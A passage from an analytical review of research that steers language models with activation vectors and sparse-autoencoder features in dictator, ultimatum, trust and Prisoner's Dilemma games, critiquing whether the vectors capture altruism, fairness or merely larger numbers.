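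To find out what the one-word change does inside the model, Zhang and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the selfish version from the generous one. They did this in every layer. They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by how far it points along that difference:

A = δ · d

Here δ is the difference and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If δ is (3, −1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. A positive score means the feature points from selfish towards generous.

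Results from a single pair of prompts could depend on its particular wording, so Zhang and colleagues wrote eight more pairs. Three changed the amount to $20, $70 or $128. Three swapped the adjectives for "prosocial" or "egoistic". The last two reworded the task, one by replacing "divide" with "allocate" and the other by describing the amounts as payments that each player receives. The researchers kept a feature only if every pair activated it and its score had the same sign in all nine. From these they took the 2,048 features with the largest average scores, ignoring sign. These make up 0.024% of all the features in the model's 32 layers, with the highest concentration around layer 20.

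In all nine pairs, however, x is the money that goes to the other player, so a larger share for that player always means a larger number. A feature representing "a large part of the total" could therefore pass this test as easily as one representing generosity. A pair in which x was the money the model keeps would have distinguished the two features.

Zhang and colleagues next ranked the features by which of two kinds of task activates them more. They ran the model on 90 questions that call for a quick judgement, such as whether a film review is positive, and on 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. They labelled 327 features at one end of the ranking "System 1" and 328 at the other end "System 2", after the psychologists' distinction between intuitive and deliberate thinking. The labels describe only which benchmarks activate the features, and Zhang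 and colleagues do not suggest that the model thinks in these two ways.

They then tested whether the features affect the gift or only correlate with it. They used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with values recorded on another. Patching the 655 System 1 and System 2 features changed the gifts almost as much as patching all 2,048, and patching the other 1,393 did little. Most of the effect came from the System 2 features. When the model read the generous prompt with these features set to their values from the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same swap with the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and with an equally large random sample of the unclassified features by 0.6. The gap between the two prompts is 27 points, so the System 2 features account for more than a third of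 it.

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the output tokens that a feature makes more likely, and matched those tokens against lists of keywords. The "self-interested" list includes "zero", "bottom", "tiny" and, oddly, "everything". The "fairness" list includes "half", "middle", "40", "50" and "60". No list covered giving away more than half. Of the features that matched either list, 67.4% were self-interested and 32.6% were about fairness. Patching these features had a large effect on the gifts, while patching features that matched words for feelings, such as "hate" or "fun", had little effect. The features with a large effect are thus mostly tied to words for amounts and positions. One "fairness" feature in layer 24 makes "middle", "central" and the Czech word for "middle" more likely, so it could represent a fair outcome or simply the midpoint of a range.

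The steering vector combines the 655 features. Each layer gets its own version, built from the features found there, and the first and last layers get none. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the neutral dictator prompt at strengths of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Negative values moved the gift towards nothing, and positive values moved it towards an equal split. (The vector that Sun and Zhang extracted from written dilemmas pushed the average gift past half.)

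### What happened in the other games

Zhang and colleagues then used the same vector, at strengths of 1 and −1, on six prompts that were not used to derive it. Each asks for only a whole number. The table compares the effect of positive steering with the predictions of the two formulas for altruism and inequality aversion.

| Prompt | Meaning of x | Altruism | Inequality aversion | Positive steering |
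|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, each dollar becomes 25 cents | Amount given up | Higher | Higher, up to $80 | Higher |
| Dictator, each dollar becomes four | Amount given up | Higher, up to $100 | Towards $20 | Higher |
| Ultimatum proposer | Offer | Higher or unchanged | Higher, up to $50 | Higher |
| Ultimatum responder | Minimum acceptable offer | Lower or unchanged | Higher, but below $50 | Higher |
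| Public goods, $20 each | Contribution | Higher | Higher if the others contribute | Higher |
| Trust investor | Amount sent | Higher | Up to $25 if nothing comes back | Higher |

Negative steering lowered the answer to all six prompts. Zhang and colleagues give averages only for the Trust Game, where the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. For the other prompts they published distribution curves and described the direction in words, so it's hard to say whether the vector works equally well in each game.

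The consistency is still impressive. Adding a random vector would also change the answers, but it would be unlikely to raise all six with one sign and lower all six with the other. Zhang and colleagues did not test random vectors in these games, which would have settled the question. The public goods result also rules out the crudest explanation, that the vector just makes the token "50" more likely, because a player with $20 can't contribute 50. Zhang and colleagues also point out that, unlike the Dictator Game, the new games require a player to think about what others will do.

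### Altruism, fairness or "half"

In five of the six prompts, a more generous player writes a larger number, so these prompts can't distinguish generosity from a tendency to write larger numbers. The exception is the ultimatum responder, who states the minimum offer they will accept. An altruist would accept every offer and so state the lowest minimum, but the steered model raised its minimum.

This fits inequality aversion, and Zhang and colleagues describe the positive direction as "generous or fairness-oriented". It fits a preference for larger numbers equally well, but it does not fit pure altruism, which researchers use the responder's role to measure. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steer the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards altruism and test whether 40 simulated responders accept offers of 10 to 100 tokens out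 of 100. If accepting counts as the altruistic choice, the vector from the Dictator Game would appear to increase selfishness on their test.

The dictator prompts that change the price of giving could separate fairness from a habit of answering "half". If the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar the dictator gives up, both players end up with the same amount when the dictator gives up 100 / (1 + m) dollars. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4 and 10 for m.

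| Recipient gets per dollar given up | Gift that makes payoffs equal | An altruist gives everything if |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $91 | w > 10 |
| $0.25 | $80 | w > 4 |
| $0.50 | $67 | w > 2 |
| $2 | $33 | w > 0.5 |
| $4 | $20 | w > 0.25 |
| $10 | $9 | w > 0.1 |

A vector for fairness should pull the gift towards $9 in the last row and, if it is strong enough, towards $91 in the first. A vector for altruism should pull it towards $100 in the last row and do nothing in the first, unless the model comes to value a stranger's dollar at more than ten of its own. A vector for "half" should pull it towards $50 in both. Zhang and colleagues write that the results were similar for all these prices. If so, steering makes the model give up more even when 90 cents of each dollar disappear. That would look more like a rule for dividing things that ignores what the recipient gets than like altruism. To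 tell which it is, we would need to know how large the steered gifts were, not just that they grew.

The Trust Game averages are at least compatible with such a rule. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.1-8B play a different version of the Dictator Game and found only two kinds of gift, nothing in 35% of the usable trials and half in the other 65%. Suppose the model also chooses between $0 and $50 as a trust investor. The three averages would then correspond to these probabilities of sending $50:

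| Steering | Average sent | Probability of $50 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | $2.80 | 0.06 | −2.8 |
| None | $16.40 | 0.33 | −0.7 |
| Positive | $43.20 | 0.86 | 1.8 |

Positive steering adds about 2.6 to the log odds and negative steering subtracts about 2.1. A vector that shifts the log odds of "half" over "nothing" by a roughly constant amount would produce this pattern even if the model had no understanding of trust. The assumption may be wrong, and a model that had become more trusting could produce the same averages. Neither formula predicts these averages very well, though, because an altruist sends everything or nothing and an inequality-averse investor who expects nothing back stops at $25.

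### Generosity or less selfishness

The word "generous" raised the model's average gift by only 2.7 percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. Measured in money, 90% of the contrast behind the vector is therefore the difference between a selfish player and an ordinary one. Even the "generous" model gave no more than half on average, so the contrast contains little of what people usually mean by altruism, which includes giving at a real sacrifice.

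Part of this is a ceiling effect. If the model again chooses only between $0 and $50, the log odds of giving half are −0.2 with the selfish prompt, 2.6 with the neutral one and 4.0 with the generous one. On that scale the generous side makes up about a third of the contrast instead of a tenth. The vector is probably still better described as mostly a selfishness vector with the sign reversed than as an altruism vector. That needn't make it less useful to someone who just wants a model to cooperate. But a vector that removes selfishness should have little effect where the unsteered model isn't selfish, so a weak result there wouldn't necessarily mean that the vector had failed to transfer.

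### The placebo tests

To check whether the vector simply shifts numbers, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The answer is $1, though many people say $2. The second is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five in five minutes. The third is when lily pads that double every day covered half a lake if they fill it on day 8. Steering had a negligible effect on all three, and they take this as a sign that the vector does more than change numerical outputs.

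The test is weak because the quiz questions, unlike the games, have right answers (1, 5 and 7). Steering that would greatly change an undecided dictator's gift hardly affects an answer the model is almost certain of. The quiz also has no total to divide, so a vector for "half of the total" does not apply to it.

Two other tasks in the paper come much closer to a proper control. In one, the model puts x of its $100 into a risky asset that is equally likely to double the money or lose it. In the other, it invests x for a year and gets back $1.10 for each dollar. Both prompts have the same form as the Dictator Game, in that the model allocates x and keeps 100 − x, but they involve no other person. If positive steering raised x in these tasks too, the vector would not be specific to social choices, and some of the increase in the Trust Game might come from a greater willingness to take risks.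 If x did not change, this would be the best evidence in the paper against the "larger number" explanation.

Zhang and colleagues present these two tasks as further targets, reasoning that people's social preferences are correlated with their attitudes to risk and delay. They plot the results as curves but don't state in the text whether steering changed the answers or in which direction. Averages for these tasks would be better evidence of what the vector represents than the quiz is.

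### What Zhang and colleagues conclude

Their main claim is that changing the features has similar effects in several social decisions. The evidence supports this well for short numerical questions put to this model. They also suggest that the model relies on "partially shared internal representations" across social decision problems. This is plausible, but the six prompts also all state an amount of money, define x and require a bare number as the answer, and the shared representations could be of any of these.

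Each result also comes from one model and one wording. Zhang and colleagues cite *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) among the studies in which models' choices vary substantially with the prompt, but the eight extra pairs guard against this only when selecting features, not when testing them in the new games. They also read the choice from the next-token probabilities, so the model cannot reason before choosing. A model playing the investor in the trust game could choose a different amount if it first wrote out what the other player might return, with or without the vector. Zhang and colleagues discuss different limitations, namely that they have not traced how the features combine to produce a decision or how training gave rise to them.

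### Vectors for gender and framing

Ma also extracted vectors from the Dictator Game, but for the circumstances of the choice. Each prompt described the model as a man or woman aged 20 to 60, told it whether it would meet the recipient afterwards, and presented the game as either giving or taking. In the taking version, the model could also take up to $20 from the recipient. Ma randomized these details over 1,000 trials and kept the 571 in which the model worked out the final payoffs correctly. The odds of a gift were 2.9 times as high in the giving version as in the taking version, and 2.3 times as high when the model was told it would meet the recipient. Gender and age had no significant effect.

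For each variable, Ma computed a difference-in-means vector, for example the average activations for women minus those for men. The next step removes whatever the vector shares with the vectors for the other variables. With two variables, the first vector becomes

v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / |v₂|²) v₂

Ma then defined a decision vector v_D, the average activations when the model gave $10 (half) minus those when it gave nothing, and kept only the part of the gender vector that lies along it:

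(v · v_D / |v_D|²) v_D

Ma added this result to the residual stream at each of 31 layers in turn, using 61 strengths from −30 to 30, and ran 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations.

The last formula undermines the experiment. The fraction in brackets is a single number, so what remains of the gender vector is a scaled copy of the decision vector, possibly reversed. The same would happen to the age and framing vectors. Adding such a copy should make the model more or less likely to give, whether the prompt describes a man or a woman. But Ma measured the effect by the gap between women and men in the log odds of giving, which doesn't change when both shift by the same amount.

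The results look much like this. The gap was significant in 320 of the 1,891 combinations, and in 315 of those the women gave more often, even when Ma had steered away from "female". The correlation between steering strength and the gap was below 0.05 in absolute value. Ma concludes that the method can substantially alter how such variables relate to the decision, and attributes the lack of a pattern to complex interactions inside the model. Chance is a simpler explanation. Without steering, the gap was 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.19. If 0.21 were the true gap and steering never changed it, roughly 20% of combinations would still show women giving significantly more often, and about 0.1% would show the reverse. Ma found 17% and 0.3%.

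More important for transfer, Ma also found that the vector for giving versus taking points in almost the same direction as the decision vector (cosine similarity close to 1). Ma interprets this to mean that framing is a dominant influence on the decision. However, the giving version made gifts more likely, so it was more common among trials that ended in a gift than among those that didn't. The decision vector is the difference between the averages of these two groups, so it partly reflects the prompt's wording. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only one word between their prompts.

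Ma applied these vectors only to the Dictator Game. If the decision vector had no effect when the model played the investor in the Trust Game, the model might lack a general disposition to give, or the vector might depend on a description of giving and taking that the Trust Game prompt doesn't contain.

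## From written moral dilemmas to games

The Dictator Game already contains a sum of money, a second player and a number to choose, so a vector extracted from it may carry any of these into the next game. A vector extracted from written dilemmas avoids most of this problem. Sun and Zhang built one from dilemmas about charity, colleagues and volunteering, and tested it on six games with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55. But steering changed the model's text more reliably than its choices. A second vector, for forgiveness, made some choices less forgiving even though the text sounded more forgiving.

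### Extracting altruism from prose

Sun and Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the 50 dilemmas. They collected ten responses to each dilemma, five after an instruction to be altruistic and five after an instruction to put self-interest first. GPT-4.1-mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored less. They averaged the activations over all the words of each response and took the difference in means between the altruistic and self-interested responses. They steered at layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

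Several of the ten instructions are about giving advice. One is to recommend whatever most benefits other people, however much the person acting has to sacrifice. In a game the model has to give up its own money, so the vector must transfer from recommending a sacrifice to making one. The self-interested instructions are also milder than the word "selfish" in the prompts of Zhang and colleagues, because they mention fair exchange and helping others when the sacrifice is small.

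The format changes less than it seems to, because the model still writes prose in the games, giving a brief justification with its decision. If the justification comes first, the vector could work by adding kind sentiments to it, which then lead the model to choose a matching amount. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by reading the amount directly from the next-token probabilities.

### What the altruism vector changed

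The six games include the Ultimatum Game, but only the proposer's role. None is a standard public goods game, though the Overfishing Game comes closest. Sun and Zhang describe a way to extract the decision from every response, but they report amounts under altruism steering for only three of the games.

| Game | The model's decision | Evidence for an effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gift | Dollars and ratings |
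| Ultimatum | Offer | Dollars and ratings |
| Apology | Compensation | Dollars and ratings |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | Ratings, which mostly track how often it cooperates |
| Trust | Amount sent | Ratings only |
| Overfishing | Fish taken | Ratings only |

Positive steering raised the dollar amounts in all three games that had them, and the judge's ratings in all six games. Most of the increase in ratings came between steering strengths of 0 and 3. Ratings rose fastest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the judge treats any defection as unaltruistic, so each switch to cooperation raises the rating a lot.

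The average gift of $55 is more than half, so neither inequality aversion nor a vector that only pulled the answer towards "half" could produce it. In at least some of the steered responses, the model must have given away more than it kept. There needn't have been many of these. If every gift was either $50 or $100, one $100 gift in ten would be enough to produce this average.

The vector may still just make the model prefer larger numbers, because a more generous player names a larger amount in all three games with dollar results. The Overfishing Game is the exception in the suite, since restraint there means taking fewer fish, but Sun and Zhang report only ratings for it. The higher ratings suggest that the model didn't start taking more fish, unless the judge gave more weight to the justification than to the catch. The size of the catch would be one of the most useful results they could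 add. A preference for larger numbers is also a less natural explanation for this vector than for a Dictator Game vector, because most of the advice used to build this one probably didn't involve choosing an amount.

### How much a random vector would change

Sun and Zhang compare steered responses with unsteered ones, but don't report a comparison with random vectors. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) show why that comparison matters in a related experiment, *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They extracted vectors for six emotions from people's written descriptions of events that had made them feel, for example, angry or afraid. They applied these vectors to 23 small models in seven games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game. They presented the games as workplace situations or as episodes from the strategy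 games Diplomacy and StarCraft II.

They measured two things. One is how far steering moved the answer in either direction, as a share of the possible range. The other counts a movement as positive if it goes the way experiments with people would predict for that emotion, and as negative if it goes the other way. For Llama-3.2-3B with written reasoning, the results were:

| Vector | Average movement | Average movement in the human direction |
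|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.283 | 0.067 |
| Random | 0.291 | 0.004 |

The random vector moved the choices slightly more than the emotion vectors did. The emotion vectors differ from it only in direction, and only slightly. If every combination of game and emotion had a predicted direction, a net movement of 0.067 would mean that movements in that direction totaled about 0.175 of the range and movements against it 0.108. None of the 23 models averaged more than 0.074. Agreement with people was clearest in the ultimatum responder's role, where several models exceeded 0.3.

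The size of a shift is poor evidence that a vector represents the trait it is named after. Sun and Zhang's results are stronger evidence because the amounts rose, as intended, in all three games, and a random vector would be unlikely to raise the amount steadily from $15 to $55. But a random control would show how much of the $40 increase comes from altruism.

### Steering away from altruism

Negative steering worked much less well. The model became slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went back up. By contrast, subtracting Zhang and colleagues' Dictator Game vector does lower gifts.

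The vector of Zhang and colleagues mostly separates selfish from ordinary behaviour, while Sun and Zhang's mostly separates altruistic from ordinary behaviour, judging by the games they ran without steering. They sampled 50 responses per game with each of five altruistic instructions, with each of five self-interested ones and with none. The responses without an instruction resembled the self-interested ones, both in the judge's ratings and in how far their activations pointed along the altruism vector. Subtracting this vector from an ordinary model may therefore not move it toward any particular behaviour. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

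The rise beyond −2 also casts some doubt on the positive results at high strengths. If steering strongly away from altruism can raise an offer, then part of the effect of steering strongly towards it may also come from the disturbance. As the strength grew in either direction, the responses became less varied, the model sometimes chose an amount that didn't fit its own reasoning, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Strong positive steering also made the language grandiose. The $55 gift came at a strength of 3, at the edge of the range that Sun and Zhang mostly rely on.

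### Words and choices

Negative steering changed the model's vocabulary even where it didn't make the model keep more money. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per response without steering and 1.5 times at a strength of −3. At −3, the model wrote more like the selfish player described in textbooks, but it offered more money than it did at −2.

The Apology Game shows a gap in the other direction. As the strength rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating tripled while the compensation rose by only half. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rating has no natural unit. A judge might reasonably give 20 points to a grudging payment of $50 and 60 points to a sincere payment of $75. A strength of 5 is also in the range where reasoning and choice no longer match.

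The forgiveness vector gives much stronger evidence, because ratings and choices moved in opposite directions in some games. Sun and Zhang built it the same way, using instructions that favour second chances or warn against restoring trust too easily. They tested it in eight situations based on five games, at strengths up to 3. Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in three of them: the Trust Game, a costly punishment game and a partner choice game.

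In the Trust Game, the other player had previously returned nothing, and in one version had since apologized. A forgiving investor would send more than an unforgiving one. The unsteered model tended to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and point out what it could gain by investing. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended starting cautiously with around $30. The judge found the steered model's answers more forgiving, even though they recommended sending less.

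The advice is sensible, and the vector may contain it. People who ask how to forgive someone are often told to rebuild trust gradually. Responses that recommend this would score well for forgiveness, so the vector would push the model towards gradual steps wherever someone has broken its trust. If so, the vector transferred quite faithfully, but it contains a way of talking about forgiveness that calls for smaller investments.

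In the punishment game, the vector made the model punish more, a result that is harder to explain away. The model and another player each get $25 from a shared pool, the other player takes $15 more, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Forgiveness clearly means not paying, and so does altruism, since punishment costs both players money. An inequality-averse player with α above 0.5 would punish, because punishing narrows the gap between the players from $15 to $5. In the partner game, the model chooses between someone who returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games and someone who did so in two. Neither has wronged the model, so preferring the reliable partner is weak evidence about forgiveness.

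These results matter for any experiment that scores a steered model's text, because a vector that only makes the justification warmer can raise the score even when the payment stays small. The risk is greater in Sun and Zhang's experiment because GPT-4.1-mini both selected the responses used to build the vector and rated the steered ones. Anything it treats as altruism or forgiveness, including mere style, goes into the vector and then raises the scores, a circularity Sun and Zhang acknowledge. Scores can also rise for the wrong trait. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) found that vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning moved a judge's scores for both frameworks alike.

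Money games are easier to score because researchers can count the dollars. Many moral situations outside games have no such number, and a written answer may be all researchers can score.

### Expecting altruism from others

Sun and Zhang also extracted vectors for what the model expects of other people. For expected altruism, they instructed the model to assume either that people are generous or that people look after themselves. They tested the vector by reversing the roles in the games, so that the model had to predict, for example, how much the other player, as dictator, would give it.

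The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The two kinds of vector overlap but are not the same, so steering can, at least in part, make this model more generous without making it expect more generosity.

Strategic games need both, because a player's choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose an investor in the Trust Game expects the trustee to return a fraction r of the tripled amount. Each dollar sent brings back 3r and leaves the trustee with 3(1 − r), so an altruist sends money if

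3r − 1 + 3(1 − r)w > 0

With r = 0, this requires w > 1/3, as before. With r = 0.2, w > 1/6 is enough, and once r exceeds 1/3 even a selfish investor sends everything. A vector could therefore double the number of models willing to invest by making them more optimistic about r, without making any of them more altruistic.

In other games, optimism discourages generosity. A proposer in the Ultimatum Game who expects a generous responder has less reason to fear that a low offer will be rejected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, cooperating with a cooperator takes more altruism than cooperating with a defector. If an altruism vector also raises expectations, the effects of altruism and optimism may add up in the Trust Game and partly cancel in these two games. The vector could then have unequal effects across games even if the underlying disposition is the same in all of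 them.

Separating the effects would require measuring both the model's own choice and its forecast of the other player's choice in each game. Sun and Zhang compare how both kinds of vector affect forecasts, but they do not report how the expectation vectors change the model's own choices. Their clearest result comes from the Dictator Game, where the problem does not arise because the recipient makes no decision.

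### Personality and emotion vectors

Other researchers have tested steering vectors for personality and emotion in games. Personality traits and emotions are not moral dispositions, but some should affect cooperation, and the experiments measure the models' choices.

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for the Big Five personality traits from contrasting prompts. They used them to steer the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agreeableness vector had the largest effects. Against an opponent that always defected, it raised the median rate of cooperation from 0% to 44%. Against an opponent that moved at random, it raised the rate at which the model cooperated after the opponent returned to cooperation from 0%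 to 75%, and lowered the rate of retaliation from 100% to 25%.

Unlike Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector, the agreeableness vector made a model act more forgivingly, but the model, the game and the trait all differ. Agreeableness may also be closer to cooperation than forgiveness is to sending money to someone who kept it last time. The result against the constant defector is rather striking given the payoffs. Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect, while a lone cooperator serves five years and the defector none. In a single round, an altruist cooperates with a known defector only if w ≥ 2/3, compared with w ≥ 1/4 with a known cooperator. Over ten rounds, though, the model may also have cooperated to try to change the opponent's behaviour.

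In a second version, each player first announced "cooperate" or "defect". The unsteered model's move differed from its announcement 70% of the time. With the agreeableness vector, the rate fell to 0% against an opponent described as altruistic and 10% against a selfish one. Ong and colleagues interpret this as greater honesty. They may be right, but agreeableness also makes cooperation more common, and a model that announces cooperation and then cooperates in every round would keep its word without being any more honest. Rounds in which the model announced defection would help to distinguish the two explanations.

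*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared emotion vectors with prompts that describe an emotion. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which reasons in writing before it answers. Steering it towards sadness made it give more in the Dictator Game, and steering it towards sadness or disgust made it reject more unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. The human studies cited in the paper found effects in the same directions. Across all the tasks, which also included gambles and legal judgements, prompts had strong, often extreme effects, while vectors had smaller and less reliable ones. When the models answered without reasoning first, steering was "largely cosmetic" on many tasks.

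That could mean a vector needs written reasoning to affect the decision. In Lin and colleagues' study, steering likewise changed the choices of 18 of the 23 models more when they reasoned first. But for most of these models, reasoning also increased the effect of a random vector. Longer reasoning gives any disturbance more chances to change the outcome, so a larger shift with reasoning doesn't show that the trait had more influence.

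### MetaSteer

*MetaSteer* (September 2026) also goes from text to games, but it trains adapters instead of using a steering vector. Adapters are small additions to the weights that control how each word draws on the others. Each training example contains an instruction, a named concept, one response that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The data cover more than 15,000 concepts, most unrelated to morality (one is "Boolean indicators of truth values"). After training, the adapters stay fixed, and the user names the desired trait in the prompt under the heading "Steering Direction".

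The trait therefore comes only from the prompt, and the adapters make the model follow the prompt more closely. A good result would show that this skill at following trait prompts transfers from text generation to games, not that a moral disposition does. The natural control would be the same prompt without the adapters, but the baseline in the games is a different method of prompting for emotions, from earlier work by Mozikov and colleagues.

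The games were the Dictator Game and both roles of the Ultimatum Game. The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Five emotions and three roles gave 15 combinations, with 200 runs of each. A combination scored two points if behaviour changed in the same direction as in people, one if the change was ambiguous and none if it was in the opposite direction.

| Model | Emotional prompting | *MetaSteer* |
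|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 17 |

Each model can score at most 30, and one whose behaviour moved up or down at random would score 15 on average. Across the six models, chance would give 90, emotional prompting scored 91 and *MetaSteer* scored 107. Random changes would score at least 107 about one time in 25 if the models were independent, but they probably share some tendencies, which would make such a score more likely by chance. The scoring also ignores the size of a change, although with 200 runs a responder's acceptance rate has to change by about ten percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

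Steering towards fear moved the smallest Llama model against the human direction in all three roles. Steering towards disgust did the same to responders in at least five of the six models. For disgust, the benchmark takes the human direction to be more acceptance, but the human studies that Tak and colleagues cite found that disgust makes people reject more offers. By that standard, these models would have moved in the right direction. A test of transfer that uses human behaviour as its standard needs reliable evidence about people, and the evidence on emotions in these games conflicts.

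*MetaSteer* also reports results for SocialEval, a set of 1,210 branching stories in which the model chooses what to do at each step. Its traits (prosocial, self-interested and antisocial) are much closer to moral dispositions. The average score rose for five of the six models, for example from 45.3 to 50.8 for Gemma-2-9B, and was almost unchanged for Qwen3-1.7B. Human participants scored 55.2. But in one of the four prosocial categories, the score fell from 52 to 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 25 to 6 for Gemma-2-2B.

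The paper associates better steering of text with better steering of behaviour. Across the six models, the improvement on AxBench, its main text benchmark, correlates at about 0.47 with the improvement in the money games. This is not significant, because with six models a correlation has to exceed 0.81. For Qwen3-1.7B, the text score rose from 1.35 to 1.57 out of 2, while the score in the games fell from 18 to 16.

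## From the Prisoner's Dilemma to other two-player games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took their vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and applied it to three other two-player, two-action games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could move the model from certain defection to a 92.5% preference for cooperating. But in the Stag Hunt, steering in the "cooperative" direction made the model more likely to choose the hare, which means abandoning the other hunter. The vector changes how the model plays other games without making it more cooperative in them, and much of what it captures may be tied to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

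### A direction from game histories

The prompt describes the model as a rational agent trying to maximize its own total payoff over many rounds. It lists the payoffs and states that mutual defection is the equilibrium (neither player gains by switching alone), although mutual cooperation would be better for both. It also includes an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds. The prompts come in pairs. In one prompt, both players have defected in every round, and in the other, the opponent has always cooperated.

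Lekeas and Stamatopoulos computed the vector as the difference between mean activations on contrasting prompts at layer 22, scaled it to length one, and used the same saved vector in all their experiments. Zhang and colleagues' prompts had described the model as generous or selfish, but these prompts keep the description of the model the same and change only the history. The vector could therefore represent a willingness to cooperate, a belief that the opponent will cooperate, or just the word "Cooperate" appearing many more times in the prompt.

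Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then intervened in two ways. They steered at layers 20, 22 and 24 and at every token. The additions accumulate, so a strength of 10 amounts to a push of 30 by layer 24. Clamping instead fixes the component of the activations along the vector at a value c, whatever it was before:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

They clamped only layer 22, and only the last token.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and two prompts produce the activations (2, 2) and (5, 0). Their components along v are 2.8 and 3. Steering with a strength of 1 raises these to 3.8 and 4, so the prompts still differ by 0.2 along v. Clamping at c = 1 sets both components to 1 and changes the activations to (0.92, 0.56) and (3.8, −1.6). Clamping is the cleaner test of whether this component controls the choice, because it replaces the value the prompt produced and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged.

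### Control within the Prisoner's Dilemma

Both methods worked in the game that the vector came from:

| Intervention | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.393 |
| Steering, strength −5 | 0.005 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.509 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 0.821 |
| Steering, strength 40 | 0.953 |
| Clamping, c = −30 | 0.000 |
| Clamping, c = 30 | 0.925 |

The probability rose with every increase in c between the two clamping extremes. Clamping also kept the text fluent, while steering at 10 or more did not.

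Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated these probabilities by taking the next-token probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaling them to sum to one. But the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers, so its most likely next word is neither of these. Without steering, the text continues "Please respond with your answer", and with c = 30 it continues "Please make a decision". The 0.925 therefore compares only two words, neither of which the model was about to write. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say that their results concern this measurement and not the model's full answers. The model could still defect if it reasoned first.

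### The other three games

The same saved vector was applied to prompts for the other games. In the Stag Hunt, the model's choice shifted gradually as the vector's strength changed. In the Battle of the Sexes, the choice shifted only at the extremes of the strength range, and in Matching Pennies it didn't shift.

A vector for cooperativeness should produce a null result in Matching Pennies, as this one did, because neither action is cooperative. The shift in the Battle of the Sexes is hard to interpret, since it appears only at steering strengths that badly disrupt the model's text in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the most informative of the three games, positive steering moved the model towards the hare instead of towards the cooperative choice, the stag.

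A change in altruism or inequality aversion can't produce this combination. Take a player who thinks the other will cooperate, or hunt the stag, with probability q. With Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, the dislike of unequal outcomes adds

5[βq − α(1 − q)]

to the advantage of cooperating in this Prisoner's Dilemma, and

3[βq − α(1 − q)]

to the advantage of hunting the stag. The expressions in brackets are identical, so any change in α and β that favours cooperation also favours the stag. Altruism works the same way. Each unit of w adds 3q + 4(1 − q) to the advantage of cooperating and 4q to that of the stag, and neither can be negative.

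Greater pessimism about the other player would fit slightly better. It makes the hare more attractive, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it reduces what a selfish player gives up by cooperating, from 2 if the other player is certain to cooperate to 1 if they are certain to defect. But a selfish player still always does better by defecting, so pessimism alone can't explain a strong preference for cooperation. It would also be strange to find pessimism on the positive side of a vector meant to point towards cooperation.

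The result rules out one trivial explanation, a preference for the action the prompt lists first. "Cooperate" and "Stag" both come first, so such a preference would have favoured the stag. The vector may instead push the model away from its usual action. When Llama-3-8B has to answer in one word without steering, it almost always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always hunts the stag in the Stag Hunt. Pushing it away from these actions would look like cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and like abandoning the stag in the Stag Hunt.

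The Stag Hunt result shows that a vector can have a strong and orderly effect on a second game without carrying over the trait it is named after. Anyone who had measured only how far the choice moved would have counted this result as successful transfer.

### Fresh vectors and random ones

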